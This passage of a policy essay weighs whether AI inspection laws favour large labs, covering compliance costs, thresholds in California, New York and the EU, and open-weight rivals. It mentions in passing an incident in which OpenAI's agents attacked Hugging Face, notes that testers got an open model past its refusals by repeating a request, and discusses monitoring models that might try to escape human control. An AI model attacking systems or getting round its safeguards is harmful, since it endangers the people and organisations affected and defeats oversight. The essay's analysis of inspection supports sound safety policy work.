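Anthropic accepts 14 days for itself but wants 60 to 90 in law, which is consistent with both strategic and sincere support for inspection. Either kind of company might accept a short wait alone and a longer one only if its rivals had to wait too. People who favour higher taxes seldom donate to the treasury, and this doesn't usually mean they are insincere. If Anthropic waited 90 days by itself, a less careful lab might overtake it, and the world would be no safer.

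Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, when the president had no interest in new regulation and its example was unlikely to lead to a law. It announced the waiting period and the training delay at the end of November, when power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. The September commitment is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity, even though it probably cost the company less.

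Better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity could still appear. If Congress made clear that it would pass nothing and Anthropic went on delaying its models, the hope of burdening rivals would no longer explain the delays. Anthropic could also sign a contract giving its evaluators access for several years, whatever they found. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei about states and liability, thinks the record so far is mixed, because Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. His deeper objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Anthropic races to build more powerful AI so that it can lead the race to the top, and Mowshowitz considers its idea of the top woefully inadequate.

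### Bootleggers and Baptists

The companies' motives may not matter. In a short 1983 article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, an economist then working at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that regulation tends to succeed when it has both moral and commercial supporters. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. In his account, the moral group gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for a regulation, and the commercial group has the money and persistence to get it passed.

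Yandle meant this to explain why governments pass the rules they do, and he didn't much admire the results. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in startups, applied it to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from startups as the bootleggers, and warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want. But the theory doesn't imply that rules with commercial backers are bad, since that would make almost every successful rule bad.

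A rule can be worth accepting even when a company supports it for profit, as the treaty to protect the ozone layer shows. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and spent years resisting controls. In 1986 it began to support international limits. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

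DuPont's profits depended on the treaty working, since nobody would buy expensive substitutes while cheap CFCs were still on sale. The bootleggers, by contrast, needed the Sunday law to fail, because they made their money by breaking it. A frontier lab that wanted inspection only as a barrier would fall in between. It would gain as long as inspection was expensive for its rivals, and would not much care whether the inspectors ever caught a dangerous model. So its support is no reason to reject inspection or to expect the tests to be any good.

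This usually goes wrong when the moral partner wins the argument over whether to have a rule and the commercial partner writes the details. In 1971, for example, the US government limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal power plants could emit, and plants could meet the limit cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, with support from environmental groups, then helped to get a new requirement that plants remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. Every new plant now needed expensive scrubbers, so low-sulphur coal lost much of its advantage. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this would cost billions of dollars and might make the air worse in some places, because utilities would keep their dirty old plants running for longer.

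The lesson for AI is to be wary of rules that prescribe a method instead of a result, particularly when a leading company already uses the method. Requiring embedded evaluation would be a rule of that kind, and Anthropic already has embedded evaluation. But there is an independent case for the method. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is still using a model internally, and may depend as much on how well the company monitors the model as on the model itself. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has a commercial interest too, but other people can check its argument about the timing of the incident.

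Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing comes too early. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. If she is right, a law that fixed the details now would have to rely on the judgement of the few people who know the subject, many of whom work at the labs. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring access and publication first, and setting the standards for passing an audit when the science is better.

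### Would fewer developers be safer?

Both defences have so far treated the loss of competitors as a drawback, but someone worried enough about AI might welcome it. If each frontier developer independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. Inspectors would also have less to do if there were fewer developers. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Repeating it at five companies would take under three person-years, but repeating it at fifty would take more than 26, or most of METR's current staff for a year.

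Having fewer developers might also reduce the pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. In the model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to gamble. That result is uncomfortable for supporters of inspection, and it implies that Anthropic's redactions could make the race safer.

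All of this assumes that the remaining developers stay few and are accountable to somebody. If inspection removed American startups but left Chinese labs alone, the survivors would still be racing. A handful of companies in sole control of very powerful AI could also be dangerous, since they might become too strong for any government to inspect. Amodei shares this fear. In June, he recalled that the East India Company had grown powerful enough to take on some of the functions of a state, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. Baker says Anthropic thinks AI is "too dangerous to distribute", while he thinks it is too dangerous to centralise. *taxi driver* replies that both can be true, and that Americans have already decided this about firearms.

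In Amodei's view, AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need more computing power and few companies can afford it. Publishing model weights helps somewhat, he thinks, but mostly shifts power towards whoever owns the most chips. This concentration is a reason to inspect the leading companies, but not to keep others from joining them. His strategy of a "race to the top" also needs competitors, because engineers can reward the more careful lab only if they have another to turn down.

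Amodei does not claim that fewer developers would be safer, and he insists that his rules would help challengers. Anyone who does argue that fewer developers would be safer should say openly that the rule is partly meant to keep companies out, because a monopolist would want the same law. Governments that have deliberately limited the number of electricity or water companies have usually regulated their prices and profits in return. None of Amodei's five principles would regulate the frontier labs' prices or profits.

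## What inspection would cost large and small developers

Miller, the regulatory adviser, is probably right that a ten-person startup could not staff a compliance programme, but the strictest duties in American state laws do not apply to companies that small. Whether inspection favours large developers depends on how each kind of cost changes with a company's size and on which companies legislators exempt.

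### Costs per company, per model and per site

A developer needs one safety framework whether it employs fifty people or five thousand, and little of the work involved grows with sales. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages its own use of its models, according to a summary by IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. The developer must also review the framework every year.

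Securing model weights costs a large lab more than a small one, because the large lab has more employees who could leak them and more computers to protect, but much of the engineering is the same for any lab. A developer would pay for some of this security even without a law, since the weights are its product. Only the extra security that inspectors demand counts as a cost of inspection.

If Chiodo is right that an audit team must cover every role in the development team, resident evaluators could be a heavier burden for a small developer than for a big lab, even though the big lab has more for them to look at. At a startup where ten people do ten different jobs, a full audit team would be nearly as large as the company. A lab with thousands of employees has many people in each role, so it would need far fewer auditors per employee.

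Each new model adds testing costs, so a developer that releases six models a year pays more than a developer that releases one. The cost of each test depends mostly on what the model can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that tests of hacking ability were becoming prohibitively expensive because they use ever more computing power.

Developers also face delay with each model, but the cost of that delay grows with their sales. If a new model would raise its developer's revenue by 10%, a month's delay costs a firm with yearly revenue of $30 billion about $250 million and a firm with $20 million about $170,000, which is 0.8% of revenue for both. The small firm may still suffer more if it has to pay its staff for another month out of limited savings. For a leading lab, though, delay could easily cost more than all its inspectors. An incumbent that wanted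 a barrier should therefore prefer audits to waiting periods. Amodei has asked for both, although his waiting period would delay research, not sales.

Each data centre a company owns adds to the total cost of checks, but the cost per chip falls as sites get larger.

### Published estimates

The most detailed cost estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers a draft of the European AI Act that would have required testing, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system for every general-purpose model. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months.

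The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, put the total compliance cost at about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic calculations), or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, the cost was about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The nonprofit called these costs negligible, but its figures also support the critics. The bigger model requires 33 times the investment but less than twice the compliance cost, so the smaller developer's burden is almost 20 times as heavy relative to its investment.

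The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the cost of buying all the chips, which brings the total for GPT-4 to about €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. If a startup rented chips for a single run of that size, compliance, at about €1 million, would add between 2% and 3% to its training bill instead of 0.22%.

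The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay and of resident evaluators, and it assumes that developers already have red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. A startup without a red team would have to hire one. The price of outside evaluation, about €100,000 to €410,000 per model, was an educated guess because academics and nonprofits did most of this work at the time and did not charge market rates.

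The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as The Future Society quotes it, estimated that technical documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. Those estimates predate ChatGPT and were for a company applying AI to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. They offer little evidence of what it would cost to test a frontier model for its ability to help build weapons.

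More recent prices are higher. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mostly to read the agents' messages, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits for free, which a small developer could not have afforded to do, and an investigator who depends on free credits from the company under investigation is not very independent. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

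Labour costs can be roughly estimated from The Future Society's figure of €425,000 a year for a highly paid safety researcher. At that salary, METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed would have cost about €225,000, and six full-time resident evaluators would cost about €2.5 million a year. If a lab also released four of the largest models a year at €1.4 million each, the total would be about €8 million, excluding security. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more, $1 billion over five years, but that money is meant to build up a new field rather than to inspect one company.

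No comparable figure exists for securing model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable governments, and suggests that developers would probably need government help to reach the highest. Requiring every developer to reach that level could cost far more than all the audits and tests together, while requiring companies only to describe their precautions, as New York's law does, adds little to their costs.

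Illinois may provide better figures on what audits cost. It will require an independent audit every year from 2028, while California and New York require none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, the price will depend heavily on what people mean by an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rigorous assessment of a company's safety and security practices, which would cost much more than a check of its paperwork.

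### An illustrative bill

Suppose inspection costs every developer $20 million a year. This figure is invented, and is higher than the €8 million calculated above because it allows for security and legal work. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue for three firms under different ways of paying for inspection.

| Yearly revenue | Everyone pays $20 million | Firms up to $500 million exempt | Total cost shared by revenue |
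|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% | 0.2% |
| $20 million | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm would have to spend all its revenue on inspection, so it would close, move abroad or never start. The exemption removes that cost, leaving the heaviest burden on the firm just above the threshold. That firm would spend 4% of its revenue on inspection, about 60 times the largest firm's share.

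A company just below the revenue threshold for inspection also has a reason to avoid growing. With a 10% profit margin, it earns $50 million just below the threshold. Once it crosses, its revenue has to reach $700 million before its profit after inspection costs is $50 million again. An ambitious AI company would probably not hold back for long, since it hopes to grow far beyond that. But a company with a modest, steady business might, and investors might value a company less if it was about to cross.

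This exemption doesn't hurt a leading lab's business, because a firm with $20 million in revenue is unlikely to take many of its customers soon. A firm with $500 million might, so whether the labs would also exempt mid-sized firms would be better evidence of their motives.

### Whom the laws cover

California and New York set the same threshold for their strictest duties, and the EU sets a lower one. A US developer can therefore face the strictest duties in the EU but not in California or New York.

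| Where | Training computation | Revenue | Took or takes effect | Developers under the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | About 12 by mid-2025, probably more now |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | January 2026 | Probably 5 to 10 |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | January 2027 | Probably 5 to 10 |

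In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab found summaries for 39 models and thought that about 20 more should have had one, which gives a rough idea of how many models the basic duties cover.

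The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models above the European line by mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI and two startups, Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States. Another 22 models might have been above the line. Europe's stricter duties therefore already extend to companies much smaller than the leaders, which makes Miller's complaint more persuasive there than in California.

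California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that pass both tests. In October 2025, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* noted that few companies had publicly reported passing 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI almost certainly qualify now, and a few others, such as Microsoft and Amazon, may. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register, so outsiders will soon have a better count.

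In New York, a smaller company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must still publish a short report for each new model, giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. A competent employee could write such a report in a few days.

A company's revenue includes its affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent cannot avoid the rules by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* warns that major investors might count as affiliates too. If so, a startup could lose its exemption by accepting money from Amazon or Google. Under New York's definition, companies are affiliates only if one controls the other or both are under common control, so an ordinary minority investment would not usually make an investor an affiliate.

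The penalties are also smaller relative to a large firm's revenue. New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million, but about 0.003% for one that takes in $30 billion.

### Whether cheaper training will draw in smaller firms

The law professor Kevin Frazier, in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), notes that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them. This may be because startups plan years ahead, and one that is far below the revenue threshold today could be close to it by the time it has a product.

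Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that any fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, notes that AI training is becoming more efficient and computing power cheaper, so the cost of a given capability falls to a tenth within about a year. Cheaper computing power lets a small firm afford to reach a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but more efficient training lets it build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so it may stay below the threshold.

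At the price implied by the $41 million estimate for GPT-4, 10²⁵ operations cost about $20 million and 10²⁶ about $200 million. Even at that price, a well-funded startup could afford 10²⁵ operations. Most would struggle to afford 10²⁶, and a startup that managed it would still have to earn more than $500 million before the main American duties applied. Cheaper training alone is therefore more likely to bring small firms under the stricter European rules than under the American ones.

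Many more models will cross both thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, with alternative scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. One large lab may account for many of these models, so the number of developers may be much smaller.

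Meanwhile, the newest models will cost more than ever. Epoch's central projection is that the computing cluster for the largest training run will cost $200 billion by 2030. Small firms can therefore cross a fixed regulatory threshold without getting any closer to the leaders. They would then face rules that legislators wrote for frontier models while selling models well behind the frontier.

Legislators can raise the threshold that determines which companies are covered. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California still faces. The Commission can also update its threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in April in *AI model providers'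 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

Another option is a compute threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. A rule that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. But it could stop covering a model able to help someone make a biological weapon because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was still just as dangerous.

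A capability test, which Anthropic wants eventually, avoids that problem but could be much harder on small firms. If the cost of developing a given ability fell tenfold each year, an ability that cost $200 million to develop would cost $2 million two years later. A startup could then build a dangerous model on a small budget, and the test would have to cover it. There would be a strong safety case for inspecting the startup, but the startup would also have good reason to object to the cost.

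Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute thresholds worked well partly because only large companies could afford the biggest training runs. If progress comes more from methods applied after pretraining, he expects many more companies to build frontier models. New York's law partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations. A startup that lightly adapts somebody else's huge model appears to be exempt, because it counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

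### The hyperscalers' position

A hyperscaler can spread the cost of data-centre checks over many customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check costs $3 million a year at any site. At a site that collects $3 billion in rent, the check equals 0.1% of rent, so a startup renting $10 million of computing would pay $10,000 more if the owner passed on the whole amount. At a site that collects $30 million, the check equals 10% of rent, and the same startup would pay $1 million more. Site inspection could therefore be cheap for AI startups and still ruin the small cloud companies that compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

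A size threshold would protect those companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reaching that speed took roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips then in use. At 40% of full speed, such a cluster would need about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

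A developer could evade a size threshold by splitting a training run among several smaller clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the order nor the European law created an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer had used. Closing that gap would require inspecting smaller sites or building automatic record-keeping into the chips, and either would bring small cloud companies back under the rules.

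Governments may still find it easier to check a few cloud providers than every developer. The rules would then apply to tenants through their cloud providers, as Microsoft proposed in 2023. A provider already knows how many chips each tenant rents and for how long, but it could learn more if it had to find out what the tenant is training. Google and Microsoft compete with some of their tenants, so a startup has good reason to object to giving them this information. It would be safer if the tenant reported its plans directly to the regulator and the provider confirmed only how much computing the tenant had used.

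Hyperscalers could also profit by selling compliance services. A small developer might rent secure storage for its weights from Microsoft for much less than it would cost to build its own. That would reduce the developer's fixed costs but make it more dependent on a competitor.

### Ways to reduce the advantage

The simplest remedy is to exempt smaller developers. SB 53 became easier on mid-sized developers as it passed through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. The main objection to such exemptions is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Under the American state laws, a company like that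 could train a very capable model and escape the strictest duties.

An exemption also creates a sudden cost for firms just over the threshold. Illinois gives them some time to adjust. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit duty begins in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Ninety days is not long to find an auditor when there are so few. Legislators could instead phase in the duties over several years, or add them one at a time as revenue grows, but a fast-growing lab would then be only partly inspected for a period when it was already dangerous.

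Public money could pay for the inspectors. New York has set up a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that the centre will assess advanced AI systems itself and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. The state plans to involve more than 80 researchers and let them use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. A startup tested by such a centre would not pay an auditor's fee, but it would still have to prepare the model and answer questions.

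Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to inspect some of the richest companies in the world. A public centre also competes with the labs for staff, and a hostile governor or legislature could cut its budget. Offering free testing only to smaller developers would answer the taxpayers' objection, but the centre would then get less practice on the most advanced models, where mistakes matter most.

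Fees scaled to revenue would put most of the expense on the companies most able to bear it. If the three firms in the earlier example split their $60 million total by revenue, each would pay about 0.2% of its revenue, or $59 million for the largest and about $39,000 for the smallest. New York has taken a step in this direction by charging large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), but that section of the statute does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Unless the department uses revenue or something similar, a company with revenue just above $500 million could pay as much as Google.

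Under a fee based on total revenue, Google could pay far more than Anthropic even if Anthropic's models were riskier, because Google's revenue comes largely from advertising. An inspector that gets most of its budget from two or three companies might also become reluctant to upset them. And the fee covers only the inspectors' expenses, so each developer would still have to pay its own compliance staff, whose salaries may be the larger cost for a small firm.

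Shared auditors could reduce costs for all developers. If a hacking test costs $2 million to build, ten developers sharing it would pay $200,000 each. California is creating a framework for this kind of market. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state will designate independent verification organisations and keep a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that New York is also considering state-licensed audits.

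Licensing auditors could raise the price of audits by keeping some auditors out of the market. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would add its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. A developer would then have to satisfy several sets of auditors, a fixed cost that hurts small firms most. California and New York have so far avoided some of this duplication by requiring identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

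Ball would let several private certifiers compete on cost and method under government supervision, and developers that chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Competition might make certification affordable for a startup, but it could also let developers shop for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Ball includes safeguards against this. An agency could add another by repeating a sample of the tests, as Duflo and colleagues' researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors that work for several competitors learn the secrets of each, so a startup might prefer to pay more for one that did not also work for Google.

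## Whether inspection could hold back open-weight and foreign developers

An exemption, a public subsidy or free testing can help a startup that cannot afford inspection. These remedies might not help the two kinds of rival that put the most pressure on the leading labs' prices. An open-weight developer may face duties that are impossible to carry out once its model is public, and a foreign developer may not have to obey the rule at all. The law could therefore stop open releases in the United States and leave a Chinese lab better off.

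### Duties that money cannot meet

When a company sells access to a closed model, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban a user, add a safeguard or switch the model off. After an open-weight release it can do none of this, because the copies run on other people's machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers didn't need to undo its training, because they could repeat the request until it complied.

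The effect of an inspection regime on an open-weight developer depends on which duties it contains.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and submit to audits | A cost | About the same cost |
| Test the model before release | A cost and a delay | The same, with a test that may be harder to pass |
| Monitor users and ban those who misuse the model | A cost | Impossible for copies run elsewhere |
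| Keep safeguards in place and update them | A cost | Impossible to guarantee |
| Withdraw a model that proves dangerous | Lost sales | Impossible |

A law that imposed any of the last three duties on every capable model would ban open-weight releases of those models, even if it never mentioned open weights.

Testing before release could have the same result. An examiner would reasonably test a closed model with its safeguards on, but would have to assume that somebody will strip the safeguards from an open one. If two models were equally able to help make a biological weapon, the closed one could pass and the open one fail. Open-weight developers would then face a fixed limit on how capable a model they could publish, while closed labs kept improving theirs. A startup can hope to outgrow a heavy compliance bill, but an open-weight developer could not outgrow this limit, because a better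 model would be more likely to fail.

Closed labs would gain a great deal from such a ceiling. In the earlier two-firm example, each lab has a unit cost of 10, the price is 40 and each lab earns a profit of 900. If someone published an equally good model that any cloud company could run for 15 a unit, neither lab could charge more than 15. They would sell 85 units between them and earn about 213 each. Banning the open model would return each lab's profit to 900. Real open-weight models are somewhat worse than the best closed ones, so the labs can charge more than this example implies, but customers will pay only a limited premium for a model that is a few months ahead.

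The commercial benefit doesn't affect whether the danger is real. If a published model turned out to help people make weapons, nobody could take it back. AISI also values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. The incident shows how closed models can hinder a defender, although the labs could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access.

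Amodei doubts that the argument also applies to biology. He writes that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The case for irreversible release does look stronger for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw in days. Legislators could restrict only the open models that fail a biological test.

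### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and planned to publish its weights. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a developer cannot revoke published weights or update their safeguards, while OpenAI warned about distillation and wanted open models to fit within a national framework, which it had not described.

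David Sacks said that heavier scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Rules that kept those models off the market would benefit the closed labs, as the two-firm example shows, but Sacks had no special evidence that the labs wanted the rules for that reason.

The industry letter in favour of open weights appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the number of signatories eventually passed 270. The final version, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

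Signing the letter required few concessions from OpenAI. It acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. It opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", but it supports rigorous evaluation and does not discuss whether testing before release should be compulsory. A company could therefore sign it and still ask for a test that few powerful open models would pass.

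Axios suggested that a company's business model helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI make money mainly by selling access to models that nobody else has. Cohere's position also fits its business. It publishes its own models, including its most powerful one, Command A+, as Madison McLauchlan of BetaKit reported, so Gomez had a further commercial reason to distrust rules that the closed labs might write. But business models do not explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic refused. Both companies sell the same kind of product, and both were preparing to list their shares. Signing would have spared Anthropic some bad publicity with little downside, so its refusal probably reflects a real disagreement with the letter.

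Amodei explained the disagreement in a July 27 statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. A lab that wanted protection above all else would have had good reason to stay quiet, since some officials were already considering the ban.

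His own proposal is compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wants the tests to establish whether open weights add to the risk, and he points to research on training methods that might make open models safer. This answers the charge that he wants to prohibit open weights as a category, but he did not specify how an examiner should treat safeguards that users can remove. If an open model failed whenever it would be dangerous without those safeguards, his test could have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models.

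Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect developers who meet stated conditions. If developers could meet these conditions before release, inspection would become a cost again. This arrangement would also leave the public exposed to any risks not foreseen when the conditions were written.

### How far behind the rivals are

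Inspection matters more to competition when rivals are close. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publicly available closed model had first reached its score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for early 2026. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Raschka's figures don't show the lag narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

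A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in the abilities that inspectors care about. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. So the open models that compete hardest for ordinary customers may not be the most dangerous ones, and a test for dangerous abilities alone would let more of them through than a compute threshold would.

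Many customers will accept a model that lags behind the best ones if it is cheap enough. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with either of the two Claude models it compared, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the attack, so the costs aren't directly comparable, but a customer with an easier task might not notice the difference in capability.

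These lags are short compared with the delays inspection might bring. A 30-day test before release, if it applied only to the leading American labs, would take up about a third of their 93-day lead over Kimi. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new frontier model in research could take up most of it. The labs' real lead may be longer, since Raschka counts from public release and they often have a model in private before then. The extra time helps them in research, but customers can only buy released models.

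### Inspection in one country

An inspection rule that binds only domestic firms hurts them. Suppose one of the two firms in the example is foreign, and inspection raises only the domestic firm's unit cost, from 10 to 12. The domestic firm's profit falls from 900 to about 822, the same loss as if it had volunteered for inspection. The foreign firm sells a little more at a slightly higher price, and its profit rises to about 940.

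A leading lab whose main rivals are foreign should therefore oppose a rule that applies only in the United States. If it asks for one anyway, it may be sincere, it may worry more about domestic rivals, or it may expect other countries to adopt the rule too. A domestic rule would hurt American open-weight developers most. If Amazon could not meet it, Amazon could not publish a successor to Ergo, but anyone in the United States could still download Kimi, a Chinese model.

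Anthropic made a similar complaint on its own behalf in June, when the government put export controls on its two newest models. The order distinguished between users by nationality, which Anthropic could not practically enforce on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models worldwide, The Next Web reported. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried officials. The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights also argued a month later that a restriction takes the capability away from people who follow the rules and leaves it with everyone else. Export controls are much harsher than inspection, but in either case customers can switch to a supplier that isn't covered.

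### Market access as a lever

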